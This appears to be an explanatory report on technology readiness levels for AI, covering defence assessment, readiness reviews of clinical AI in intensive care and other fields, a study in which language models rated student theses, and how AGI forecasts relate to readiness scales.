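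Allies were at least discussing the idea. ITEC's *Mind the Gap* (2026), a debate at a defence training conference in April, started from the complaint that decision-makers and developers struggle to read TRLs as signs of trust. The debate did not commit any government to anything.

US policy in 2026 has emphasised speed. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda of 9 January that set a "wartime-speed" agenda for AI. (The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.) Courtney's guide for programme managers, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement among the demands of the AI strategy memorandum.

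Evaluation work continues. The department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have asked companies for testing software and for benchmarks that the government would define, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. Congress has separately ordered a framework for the cybersecurity of the AI that the department buys. According to a Washington Examiner commentary, *Binders won't stop bullets*, the first progress report was due in mid-June 2026 and that deadline has passed. The framework would cover part of what Browne and Bailey call governance.

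It is also unclear who would run an AIRL assessment. Browne and Bailey suggested the test community or the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that the department renamed the latter the Super Intelligence Office on 18 November 2026.

A 30-day deadline for a new model would make some of the five criteria harder to meet than others. If the simulator already exists, a computer can run 3,000 simulated tests overnight, so justified confidence might still be achievable in time. Retraining operators, rewriting procedures and repeating a legal review take people's time, and a unit that received a new model every few months might never restore its human readiness before the next one arrived.

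## Readiness levels in medical AI

The defence AIRL rates one system at a time, before anyone relies on it. Medical researchers have mostly used readiness levels to survey whole fields. For example, they collect the published studies of AI in intensive care, give each study a level, and count how many models have come close to use with patients. The counts have been low so far, but they leave out much of the AI that hospitals use.

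### NASA's levels in clinical terms

In *Machine learning in intensive care medicine* (2020), Fleuren, Thoral and colleagues adapted NASA's nine technology readiness levels to machine learning in hospitals. Three intensive-care doctors and a machine-learning researcher rewrote the definitions until all four agreed.

| Level | Clinical definition | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problem identified | Literature review that finds a gap a model could fill |
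| 2 | Model proposed | Project plan, with data set and outcomes chosen |
| 3 and 4 | Model developed | Tests on data from the same source as the training data |
| 5 | Model validated | Tests on other data, such as another hospital's records |
| 6 | Real-time testing | Model runs in the hospital's systems, but staff do not see its output |
| 7 | Workflow implementation | Staff see the output in a "phase 2" study of safety and usability |
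| 8 | Clinical outcomes evaluated | "Phase 3" study that compares patients with and without the model |
| 9 | Model integrated | Long-term evaluation in routine care |

The phases come from drug research, where phase 2 is a fairly small trial and phase 3 is a large comparison with existing treatment. The panel merged levels 3 and 4 after rating 20 papers.

Some of these levels are easier to reach than the TRLs with the same numbers. To reach TRL 5, the bracket detector needed a mock-up of the production line, whereas a medical model can reach level 5 on stored records from a second hospital. Level 6 on the medical scale requires a test in shadow mode, which Lavin and colleagues' MLTRL does not require until level 8. Levels from medical reviews are therefore not comparable with those from other fields.

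### Three counts in intensive care

Fleuren and colleagues tried their scale on 172 papers, and at least one intensive-care doctor rated each paper. A team in Rotterdam then used the scale for a full systematic review, *Moving from bytes to bedside* (van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues, 2021). *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) is the follow-up and covers studies from July 2020 to June 2024.

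| Review | Studies | Level 4 or below | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleuren and colleagues | 172 | 160 (93%) | 8 (5%) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| van de Sande and colleagues | 494 | 441 (89%) | 35 (7%) | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Berkhout and colleagues | 1,263 | 936 (74%) | 302 (24%) | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The first two rows cover much of the same literature, so only the last two are useful for measuring change.

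Neither Rotterdam article reports how often two raters gave a study the same level. This matters most at the top of the scale, where a few papers can change the result. Van de Sande and colleagues put all ten of their clinical trials at level 8, including a three-patient study of blood-pressure control after heart surgery. Under Fleuren and colleagues' definitions, a study that small looks more like level 7.

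### Whether more models reached patients

Between the two Rotterdam reviews, the share of studies at level 6 or above fell from 3.6% to 2.0%, but their number rose from 18 in a search covering 29 years to 25 in one covering less than four. Within the later period, this share grew from 1% in 2020 to 3% in 2024, an increase that Berkhout and colleagues call minimal. More models are being tried in hospitals each year, but the number of early-stage papers has grown much faster.

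The later figure may also be lower because Berkhout and colleagues excluded models meant for use beyond the intensive care unit. This rule would probably have excluded a trial counted in the 2021 review, which tested a warning system for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that also covered the emergency department and ordinary wards. Hospitals have good reasons to buy one warning system for the whole building, so the rule may remove some of the models most likely to be in use.

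The number of early-stage papers has grown because a team can train a model on an existing research database and publish the result without working with any hospital. Of the 1,215 studies that developed a model, 562 used a version of MIMIC, a research database of patient records from a Boston hospital. China produced 30% of the studies at level 5 or below but only one of the 25 above level 5, while the United States produced nine of the 25.

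The clearest improvement is at level 5, where the yearly share of studies rose from 14% in 2020 to 34% in 2024. These studies test models on outside patients, which is progress because models often do worse on patients from another hospital. However, the outside patients can come from a second public database, so reaching level 5 does not show that a hospital wanted the model.

The models that reached the bedside also had different uses from those that did not. A third of the studies at level 5 or below used models to predict which patients would die, but none of the 25 studies above level 5 did. About half of those 25 used models to analyse images or video. A program that reads scans does work that staff already have to do, whereas a doctor who learns that a patient has a 60% risk of death may have no way to change the treatment in response.

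None of the 30 studies of generative AI had put a language model into clinical work. That count ends in June 2024 and is already old for such a fast-moving technology. *Validating Digital Scribes* (2026) applies the same nine levels to programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, one of the main uses of language models in clinics.

### Reviews of other fields, and a disagreement about newborns

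Outside intensive care, the pattern is similar. *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems* (2025) rated 86 studies of programs that take a patient's history or decide how urgent a case is. It placed 88% at level 5 or below and 7% at level 6 or above, including two studies at level 9. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (2026) covers programs that sort referral letters to specialists. Of its ten studies, one was at level 3, eight at level 4 and one at level 7. Staff at a working hospital used the level 7 program voluntarily to correct cases that people had misclassified.

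The largest of these other reviews is *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, which covers 239 studies of AI for patients with electrodes implanted in the brain. Its two raters put most systems at early to intermediate readiness levels. Only 14 studies tested a model on outside data, and 13 tested one prospectively, on patients who entered the study after it began. The typical human study had 20 participants, too few to establish that a model would work for other people.

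Two papers on children's intensive care show how much a rating depends on who assigns it. *Artificial Intelligence in NICU and PICU* (2022) rated most published studies of newborns and children at TRL 7. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* (2026) reviewed 46 studies of models that predict deaths around birth and rated them all at TRL 3 to 5, mostly at 3. The two papers cover different studies, but it is very unlikely that the technology regressed by four levels.

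The 2022 rating is probably the wrong one. TRL 7 requires a prototype in its operational environment, but according to the paragraph that gives the rating, few or none of the systems had been deployed in a real unit. Perhaps the authors counted a model as tested in operation because its data came from real patients. The 2026 review has stricter requirements for TRL 7, including a connection to the hospital's record system, a study of whether clinicians can understand and act on the output, and a pilot with new patients.

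### Where trials and regulatory approval belong

*RAIL* presents a unified nine-level ladder for clinical AI, built from a systematic review and a Delphi survey of experts. There is a good case for seeking such a consensus, because the published clinical scales put trials and approval at different levels.

Fleuren and colleagues reserve levels 7 and 8 for prospective trials and do not mention regulators. A medical engineering journal now asks authors to state a TRL, and its editorial, *The Need for Demonstrated Clinical Translational Evidence in Submissions* (2026), places both full-scale trials and regulatory submissions, whether under way or complete, at TRL 7 to 8. TRL 9 requires wide adoption, long-term outcome data and monitoring after the product goes on sale. The journal wants papers at TRL 5 or above, which gives authors a reason to overstate their level.

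The deep brain stimulation review puts regulatory clearance at TRL 9, one level later than the Joint Research Centre's rubric does. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* (2026) is looser, assigning TRL 8 to 9 to systems that are "clinically validated, regulatory-ready, or routinely deployed". A system can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, since a company can prepare its regulatory paperwork without a trial and a hospital can use a program every day that no regulator has examined.

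Approval is also weak evidence that anyone has run a trial. Berkhout and colleagues cite a review of AI products approved by the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. Fewer than 2% of the products had detailed scientific publications on their safety and efficacy. A product could be at TRL 8 for its approval and TRL 5 for its published evidence, so a clinical rating should report the two levels separately.

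In another Delphi study, *Integrating Patient Perspectives Into the Digital Health Technology Readiness Framework*, de la Torre, Montane and colleagues (2025) object that ordinary TRLs do not explicitly account for patients' involvement, which affects whether people can and will use a product. They propose adding patient involvement to the levels for digital health, much as Hobbs and colleagues added operators' trust to the levels for spacecraft.

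### The Mayo Clinic Laboratories exercise

A reviewer usually cannot tell from a published paper alone how good the code is or whether the developers have consulted the staff. People inside a hospital can judge both, and Mayo Clinic Laboratories has a short exercise that teaches them to rate a project on the MLTRL scale.

The reader plays the lead physician of a health-care facility and has to choose the readiness level of a model built by the facility's data scientists. The model is meant to identify patients who are likely to have a bad experience when they visit the laboratory. The data scientists call it a proof of concept for clinical research. It uses representative real data, its data pipeline is of prototype quality, and the team has identified the users. But the team has not started its stakeholder analysis or written product-quality specifications.

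The project is at MLTRL 4. Its model uses real data, which puts it beyond the early research levels, but the project does not yet have the data governance, product standards and regulatory compliance that levels 5 and 6 require.

The exercise is an easy test of judgement because the description contains the phrase "proof of concept", which is the name of level 4. Real projects are harder to classify. If this team had also put its model on a screen at the reception desk, staff would already be using it, but it would still lack the specifications required for level 5. It would stay at level 4 under MLTRL, whereas a reviewer using the clinical scale might give it a 7.

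The exercise also recommends using MLTRL's cards to plan clinical trials. A trial protocol has to describe the intervention and its possible harms, and an up-to-date card would already contain much of this information. Christopher Garcia, who co-wrote the exercise, later helped develop an AI tool that assesses the readiness of medical software. *Streamlining medical software development with CARE lifecycle and CARE agent* (Hart, Day and Garcia, 2025) presents the tool.

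### Products without papers

Literature reviews can rate only published work. Fleuren and colleagues acknowledge this but expect developers to publish well-tested models. That is reasonable for university researchers, who need publications, but a company may prefer to keep its results private. A hospital that installs a program also has little reason to write a paper about it. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) warns that data on commercial use is often not public, so its ratings describe the literature and not the market.

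van de Sande and colleagues tried to check for missing products by searching a database of FDA-approved AI, and found no further models for intensive care. This is some evidence that the gap was real in 2020, but such a database omits software sold without approval. By 2021 hundreds of US hospitals had a sepsis warning from Epic, a maker of patient-record systems, which Epic had sold without FDA clearance.

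The absence of studies at level 9 is therefore weak evidence that no hospital uses AI routinely in intensive care. The counts are better evidence that most research projects end before anyone tries the model on a ward, but this evidence is still indirect because Berkhout and colleagues did not follow individual models over time. If a model was at level 4 in a 2021 paper and reached level 7 in a later one, the review would count the two papers separately.

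### Use and benefit to patients

Epic's sepsis warning also shows that a widely used system can perform poorly. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their hospital's records and reported in 2021 that it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The warning was nevertheless at TRL 9 by the Joint Research Centre's standard of commercial use.

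Level 8 on the clinical scale comes closer to measuring benefit, since it requires a study of patients' outcomes. But the study can have any result, so a model that made no difference to patients would also be at level 8. The outcomes also differ in importance. Van de Sande and colleagues report significantly better patient outcomes in seven of their ten trials. These seem to include two trials of a program that drew up lists of patients' medical problems. The lists included 41% of the problems instead of 9%, but that is an improvement in record-keeping. Another of the trials, with 142 patients, found that a sepsis warning cut deaths in hospital by 12.4 percentage points, which matters far more but needs confirmation in a larger group.

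In April 2025, Rossetti and colleagues published a larger trial of a system in live use, which Berkhout and colleagues mention as an example of what their focus on intensive care left out. The program looks for signs of worry in nurses' records, such as extra measurements or comments at unusual hours, and warns the team that a patient may be getting worse. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the warnings or continue as before, and followed about 60,000 hospital stays. Patients in units with the warnings had a 36% lower risk of death at any given time. They also had a 25% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care, which could look like harm if seen alone but was presumably because staff acted sooner.

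Two recent reviews use scales with evidence of benefit at the top. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* (2026) uses six stages, the last of which requires evidence on patient outcomes, service outcomes or costs good enough to guide decisions about routine use. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* (2026), on liver disease, uses five levels. Level 4 is an authorised device or a working installation with continuing oversight, and level 5 is demonstrated benefit to patients or health systems. On that scale, Epic's warning would have been at level 4 at best in 2021, while the nurses' warning system could be placed at level 5.

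## One set of projects rated on three scales

The readiness scales have mostly been tried on different projects, so two ratings may differ because of the projects, the scales or the raters. In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez of Mexico's Instituto Politécnico Nacional ruled out differences between projects by having language models rate the same ten student theses on three scales. The first two were the original TRLs and the Joint Research Centre's version of them. The third, their own *unified AI Readiness Level* (unified AIRL), merges the Centre's version with MLTRL and the six dimensions of Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues. It is a different scale from the defence AIRL.

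### The evidence ladder

The unified AIRL is for rating a project from a written description alone. MLTRL reviewers need to inspect the code and question the team, which outsiders can rarely do. Vasquez and colleagues therefore based their nine levels mainly on where a team tested its system, which most descriptions mention.

| Unified AIRL | Evidence | TRL | MLTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principles stated, no experiment yet | 1 | 0 |
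| 2 | First experiments on sample or synthetic data | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Measured results on benchmarks or simulations | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | All the parts work together in a controlled setting | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | Tests on real, representative data in a relevant environment | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | Works inside a larger process, shown to people outside the team | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | Prototype runs in the operational environment | 7 | 6–7 |
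| 8 | Complete and verified, with any certificates the field requires | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | Long-term use, with monitoring for drift and a process for retraining | 9 | 9 |

Some of these matches are approximate. Level 7 requires a pilot or a trial on live data, whereas a team can pass MLTRL 7 on stored data. Level 5 requires both real data and a relevant environment, and a project can have one without the other. Photographs saved from the bracket factory are real data, but a relevant environment would also require a mock-up of the production line. A rater who looks only at the data will give a 5 to many projects that have been tested only in the laboratory.

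Level 9 is stricter than TRL 9, because a system in daily use without monitoring stays at level 8. Raters give no credit for plans, and they pick the lower level when they hesitate between two. The minimum rule applies to a system's essential parts, as in MLTRL. A team that builds on a ready-made model does not get that model's level, so a start-up cannot claim level 9 just because millions of people use the language model behind its product.

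The Joint Research Centre dealt with breadth by giving a technology several ratings. The unified AIRL gives it one, based on the breadth its developers claim. Suppose the bracket detector has completed a pilot on one production line. If its developers describe it as a detector of cracks in one type of bracket, it is at level 7. If they describe the same software as a detector of defects in metal parts, the pilot covers only a small part of the claim, and the rating might fall to 3 or 4. This discourages exaggeration, but it also lets a team gain several levels by narrowing the claim in its abstract. A reader who sees only the rating cannot tell a 7 for one type of bracket from a 7 for all metal parts, which the Centre's chart would have shown as separate points.

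### Caps on the level

The six dimensions do not have scales of their own in the unified AIRL. Each can only set a cap, which is 9 (no limit), 6 or 4 depending on how serious the problem is. The rule is

level = min(e, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅, c₆, r)

where e is the level that the test evidence supports and c₁ to c₆ are the six caps. The last term, r, is 7 if the system belongs to a regulated field and its description mentions no certificate, and 9 otherwise. A diagnostic program in daily use at 20 hospitals would therefore get a 7 until its makers reported a regulator's approval.

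A cap applies only if the description states the problem. Vasquez and colleagues treat an omission as neutral because the rater has only the written description. This rule penalises candour, since an author who admits that the data was poor gets a 4, while one who doesn't mention it may get a 5 or a 7. The raters in *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* chose the lower level when in doubt. The unified AIRL also uses the lower level when test evidence is in doubt, but does not apply this rule to the six dimensions.

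### The panel, and a thesis that fell from 7 to 4

RAIL, the program that gives the article its title, splits the rating among eight instances of a language model. In early trials, a single model applying all the rules at once tended to mark projects down for subjects the text did not discuss. It also let strong results outweigh problems the text did state. In RAIL, one instance proposes a level from the test evidence alone. Six others each check one dimension without seeing the other instances' answers, and must quote the sentence that justifies any cap. Ordinary code then takes the lowest of the proposed level and any caps. The eighth instance, the "chief expert", reviews the whole file and can lower the result but not raise it.

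One of the ten theses, from 2024, concerned segmentation, in which a program labels the regions of an image. Its author had put the finished model on a public cloud service. The evidence rater took this for a prototype in operation and proposed level 7, but one of the dimensions carried a cap of 4. If the other dimensions had no caps, the calculation was

min(7, 4, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, r) = 4

whether r was 7 or 9. Vasquez and colleagues do not say which dimension was at fault. They do concede that the 7 was debatable, since a web address that anyone can reach is not a pilot with real users.

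The final 4 may be right, but the cap hid the mistake in the evidence rating without correcting it. If the thesis had not mentioned the problem behind the cap, the calculation would have returned 7, and only the chief expert could have lowered it. The chief expert never lowered a result in the cases that Vasquez and colleagues audited.

The panel's eight raters were also all the same model, Qwen3-32B, with different instructions, so their ratings probably share errors that ratings by a lawyer, an engineer and a doctor would not.

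### Ten theses, four sets of ratings

The master's and doctoral theses were in robotics and computer vision and came from one research centre in Mexico City. Another language model, Google's Gemini Pro, summarised each thesis's experiments, and the raters received this summary with the title, abstract and conclusions. A single instance of Qwen3-32B rated every thesis once on each of the three scales, and the panel then rated them again on the unified AIRL. The table shows the number of theses at each level.

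| Scale and rater | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRL, single rater | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Joint Research Centre's version, single rater | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Unified AIRL, single rater | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Unified AIRL, panel | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

The original TRLs and the unified AIRL have the same mean with a single rater, but they do not agree on the individual theses. Seven of the ten got a different level, four of them higher on the unified AIRL and three lower. (Readiness levels are ordinal, so the means are only a rough summary anyway.)

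Moving from one rater to the panel changed two ratings, both from 5 to 4. One was for a thesis on detecting tomatoes, which the panel's data-quality rater capped at 4 after finding a sentence, in Spanish, saying that the classes in the real validation set were unbalanced. The single rater had the same text and applied no cap. Vasquez and colleagues take this as evidence that a model with one narrow job finds problems it misses when it judges everything together. That is plausible, and the quoted sentence makes it easy to check. It is less clear that the problem deserved a cap of 4, because a real crop rarely contains equal numbers of every class, and a balanced test set might have been less realistic.

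There were only two changes, each of one level, so they could also be due to chance. A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and Vasquez and colleagues ran each set-up with a single random seed. Repeating each rating ten times would have shown how much the single rater's ratings vary between runs.

The panel took about 131 seconds per thesis on one desktop graphics card, compared with 22 for the single rater. The panel is still far cheaper than a meeting of experts. Vasquez and colleagues mainly want to use it to label training examples for other classifiers, which would also learn the panel's mistakes.

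### Why the Joint Research Centre's version came out highest

The single rater put six of the ten theses at level 7 on the Joint Research Centre's version of the scale. One was a 2009 thesis whose algorithm reconstructed the shape of a single physical object with a real stereo camera. The rater noted that a test "limited to a single object" left the algorithm's generality uncertain, but still gave the thesis a 7, compared with a 5 on the other two scales.

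Vasquez and colleagues blame this on asking for one overall judgement. The model gave a higher rating because the camera and the object were real, and nothing required it to lower the rating for the narrow test. They are probably right that 7 is too high, since few master's students finish with a system one step from deployment.

But the scale itself can hardly account for the gap of 1.5 levels between the first two rows of the table. The Joint Research Centre's main change to the original TRLs was to add a second axis, for generality, and the experiment removed it by asking for a single number. On one of the Centre's charts, the rater could have shown the reconstruction thesis's limited generality by giving it one rating for a single object in a laboratory and a lower one for objects in general.

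The wording of the prompts may explain much of the rest. Mankins's 1995 white paper, the basis for the first prompt, defines TRL 7 as a demonstration in a space environment. If the prompt kept that phrase, a model would be less likely to give a 7 to any project on the ground, and the original TRLs would look strict for a reason unrelated to AI. Rewriting both prompts in the same plain words would test this. A panel of raters for the original TRLs would also have been useful. Only the unified AIRL had a panel, so the experiment cannot show whether one would also have corrected the high ratings on the Centre's version.

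The main limitation is that no human expert rated the theses, so the results show which set-ups give higher ratings but not which are more accurate. Vasquez and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a larger collection with expert ratings. Until then, the panel's low scores are evidence of caution but not of accuracy, since a program that subtracted one level from every rating would look equally cautious.

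### A language model compared with experts

One earlier study did have expert ratings. Betancourt, Coral and colleagues (2025), whose work *RAIL* summarises, built a chat assistant that questions a developer and estimates the TRL. They trained two older language models, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on about 2,500 examples about TRLs, then tested the assistant on eight real prototypes. It matched the experts' level for four and was one level off for three.

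The study covered only eight prototypes, and four matches out of eight are compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 84%. Current models are also much more capable than the two it tested. The study used ordinary TRLs, so it did not test whether a model can judge data rights or the breadth of a claim.

An assistant that agrees with experts half the time could be poor or about as good as another expert, depending on how often experts agree with each other.

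### How far human raters agree

Agreement can be very low. In *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, Townes found no evidence that anyone had established the reliability of NASA's scale, and tested a reworded version with an extra level 0. Five people with experience of assessing technology each rated up to ten technologies from one- or two-page summaries. Four of them rated all ten again at least two weeks later.

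Townes measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was −0.05 in the first round and 0.21 in the second. One technology received ratings of 4, 3, 4, 9 and 3. Individual raters were not very consistent between rounds either. Their agreement with their own earlier ratings was about 0.53, and one rater moved a technology from 3 to 8.

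The raw ratings allow a rough comparison between how often people agreed with each other and how often the chat assistant agreed with its experts. In the second round, four raters and ten technologies give 60 pairs of ratings. The two people chose the same level in 14 pairs (23%) and came within one level in 26 (43%). The corresponding figures for the assistant and its experts were 50% and 88%. On average, the two people were almost two levels apart. This is slightly more than the 1.7 levels between the highest and lowest rows in the table of theses, so the choice of rater can matter as much as the choice of scale.

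The comparison is biased in favor of the assistant. Townes recruited volunteers by email, gave them little training and showed them the kind of summary that universities use to advertise inventions, whereas Betancourt and colleagues' assistant could ask questions. The pilot was also very small, and none of it was specific to AI.

Health research offers a more encouraging result. Salvador-Carulla, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation of the technology readiness levels for impact assessment in implementation sciences*, wrote a checklist for rating health and social programmes and asked researchers to apply it to six real projects. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when the differences between ratings come from the projects and near 0 when they come from the raters. With seven raters it was 0.70, but so uncertain (0.18 to 0.95) that they called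 the reliability poor. After they improved the checklist and the project summaries, the correlation was 0.90 with ten raters.

This figure describes the average of all ten raters, which is much steadier than any one of them. If R is the reliability of the average of k raters, then

reliability of one rater = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

For the second round this gives 0.90 / (10 − 9 × 0.90), or about 0.47. For the first round it gives 0.25, close to the 0.21 that Townes found for single raters in his second round. The two studies therefore differ less than they appear to from their headline numbers, and in both, a single person judging readiness from a short description is unreliable.

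The rise from 0.25 to 0.47 suggests that better materials help, but Salvador-Carulla and colleagues changed the summaries and the checklist together, so either change could have caused it. Four of the ten raters had also seen the projects in the first round. Averaging ratings helps more than improving the materials, so a funding body that wants a dependable TRL would do better to ask several people to rate the project separately than to search for the best-qualified assessor.

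Published reviews of AI research do not always allow such a check. *Artificial intelligence for Traditional Chinese Medicine classic formula development* (2026) settled every readiness rating by consensus and states that it reports no measure of agreement. It does publish the evidence behind each score, so that others can repeat the rating. For *Artificial intelligence in eating disorder research* (2026), two authors independently classified 66 studies and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure covers all of the review's categories together, so agreement on readiness alone could have been lower.

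## Whether readiness levels have informed AGI forecasts

No major forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) appears to have used technology readiness levels. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do virtually any cognitive task at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Forecasters use surveys, computing trends and historical comparisons to estimate when it will arrive, whereas readiness assessors rate what already exists. The Joint Research Centre came closest to combining the two when it used its charts to discuss when AI would transform society and tested them as a forecasting tool on one broad technology, the virtual assistant.

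### TRL 9 and transformative AI

Ross Gruetzemacher, who studies AI progress and transformative AI, sat on the expert panel for both editions of the Joint Research Centre's report. *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* names the depth, breadth and timelines of AI's effect on society as the main unanswered questions.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues take their definition of radically transformative AI from Gruetzemacher's work: AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They argue that a technology can do this only if it is highly general and either becomes mainstream or reaches critical parts of society, which requires TRL 9. The robot vacuum cleaner is at TRL 9 but has changed little, whereas a robot that did all the cleaning would affect millions of jobs and the way people organise their homes.

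The claim about TRL 9 is plausible, but a technology can be widely used before it is proven. The paper notes that companies sometimes sell products before they are ready. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million users two months later. Schools had to rethink homework long before anyone could call ChatGPT proven.

The claim about generality is weaker. The paper gives electricity and cars as examples of transformative technologies, but a car does only one job. It also says that whether a technology is transformative does not necessarily depend on how many uses it has, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about the top right corner a few pages later. A narrow AI system that did only AI research could also change a great deal.

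No corner of any chart represents AGI, because each technology has its own generality levels. The top right corner of the cleaning chart, for example, represents a robot that can clean anything but may still be unable to hold a conversation. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues avoided AGI deliberately. In the first edition, they dismissed "human-level machine intelligence" as a dubious term for something that nobody can properly evaluate. They nevertheless listed "high-level machine intelligence", a similar term from a survey of AI researchers, as an example of radically transformative AI. They gave no date for AGI and offered the charts only for short-term and mid-term forecasting, which they thought everyone was "still terribly bad" at.

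The first edition pointed to four technologies whose charts might indicate massive transformative power: speech recognition, facial recognition, text recognition and self-driving cars. The second edition dropped these examples. Both editions singled out virtual assistants, because companies can put them on every phone and in every home.

### Virtual assistants, charted by decade

The Joint Research Centre defined three generality levels for virtual assistants and gave them the same ratings in 2020 and 2022.

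| Generality level | What the assistant does | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers preset written questions on one subject, such as buying tickets | 9 |
| 2 | Answers spoken questions on many subjects and does simple tasks, as Siri and Alexa do | 7–9 |
| 3 | Converses on any subject, learns the user's habits and anticipates requests | 1–3 |

Level 3 also requires the assistant to understand irony, emotion and meaningful pauses. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues assigned reasoning through complex problems and making sophisticated decisions to other technologies, such as expert systems and planning, and did not expect the assistant to do either.

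They then drew the chart for 2000, 2010 and 2020. In the 1990s, personal computers could recognise speech but not converse, so level 2 assistants were at TRL 1 to 3. These assistants reached TRL 3 to 7 during the 2000s, as Google launched voice search and IBM developed Watson to compete in a television quiz. Apple released Siri in 2011, Microsoft and Amazon followed, and the rating rose to TRL 7 to 9. Researchers hardly considered level 3 assistants until level 2 assistants had reached high TRLs.

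The paper uses smartphones to illustrate why it compares whole curves instead of following a single number. Once nearly everyone owned a smartphone, a count of owners would have shown no further progress, even though phones kept taking on new tasks. A series of charts would show that progress as a move to a higher level of generality.

The December 2020 edition forecast that level 3 "may be changing rapidly to higher TRLs", citing high investment and the ubiquity of level 2 assistants. The 2022 edition repeated the sentence.

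Extrapolating mechanically from the charts would have produced a much more cautious forecast. Level 2 took about 20 years to climb from TRL 1–3 to TRL 7–9. At the same pace, level 3 would have reached TRL 7–9 in about 2040. The authors did not make this calculation, and their remark suggests that they expected a faster rise.

ChatGPT came out less than two years after the first edition. It could discuss almost any subject, follow a long exchange and explain a joke, which covers much of the open-ended conversation in level 3. But it made up facts, retained nothing about the user between conversations and never started one. It accepted only typed text, so it lacked the speech that level 2 requires. Since each level is supposed to include the ones below it, a strict assessor could not have placed ChatGPT at level 3, even though it conversed far better than any level 2 product.

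OpenAI added most of the missing parts over the next three years. ChatGPT gained a voice in September 2023 and a memory of earlier conversations in 2024. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Pulse, which prepares a morning briefing on subjects likely to interest the user. Amazon rebuilt Alexa around language models the same year. As of late 2026, assistants at level 3 are on the market, though their ability to anticipate requests is probably less mature than their conversation. They also write software and prove theorems, which goes beyond level 3, the top of the chart, because that level was not meant to include complex reasoning.

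The remark about rapid change was therefore right, and it was a better forecast than the same authors' description of translation as a "utopia" in the short or mid-term. But it could hardly have been wrong, because it was only a forecast that something "may" happen, with no date or probability.

The reasons behind the forecast were only partly right. Investment did matter, but the ubiquity of voice assistants did not help much, since OpenAI had none, and Amazon, Apple and Google, which had millions in use, had to catch up. Assistants were also expected to improve by taking in other technologies as each became ready. Instead, a single kind of model brought conversation, translation and reasoning together.

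### What AGI forecasters use instead

Readiness levels have informed an AGI forecast only if someone used a readiness level to reach the estimate. A forecast can cite or resemble the Joint Research Centre's charts without meeting this condition.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the field for RAND, a US research organisation. It discusses expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, trend extrapolation and the signal from investors' spending, but does not list readiness assessment as a method. The review is not systematic, so it could have missed a minor use of readiness levels, but probably not an influential one.

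**Open Philanthropy.** Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, deliberately ignores how good current AI is. Davidson asks what someone should believe who knows only how much effort has gone into AGI and that nobody has succeeded. Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1 in F, and n years have since passed without success. In the simplest version of his model,

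chance of AGI in the next m years = m / (F + n + m − 1)

Davidson favours an F of about 300, based on comparisons with other ambitious technologies. AI research began in 1956, so n was 64 at the end of 2020. This gives a probability of 16 / 379, or about 4%, for the 16 years to 2036. His overall estimate was higher, at 8% with a range of 1% to 18%, mainly because the number of researchers and the computing power they use were growing quickly.

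A TRL is a judgement of how far a technology has come, and Davidson's model leaves out that kind of evidence. One variant of the model resembles a readiness scale because it treats AGI as a series of goals that researchers must reach in order. A readiness assessment could have estimated how many of these goals researchers had already reached, but Davidson makes no assumption about that.

Open Philanthropy's summary contrasts his approach with that of his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who estimated what developing such a system would require and when developers could meet those requirements. Her main quantity, the computation needed for training, has no counterpart on the TRL scale.

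The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers directly when they expect certain milestones. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The Joint Research Centre cites an earlier AI Impacts survey as the source of the term "high-level machine intelligence" in its definition of transformative AI.

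METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the maturity of a product. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its new, harder tasks, and found that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

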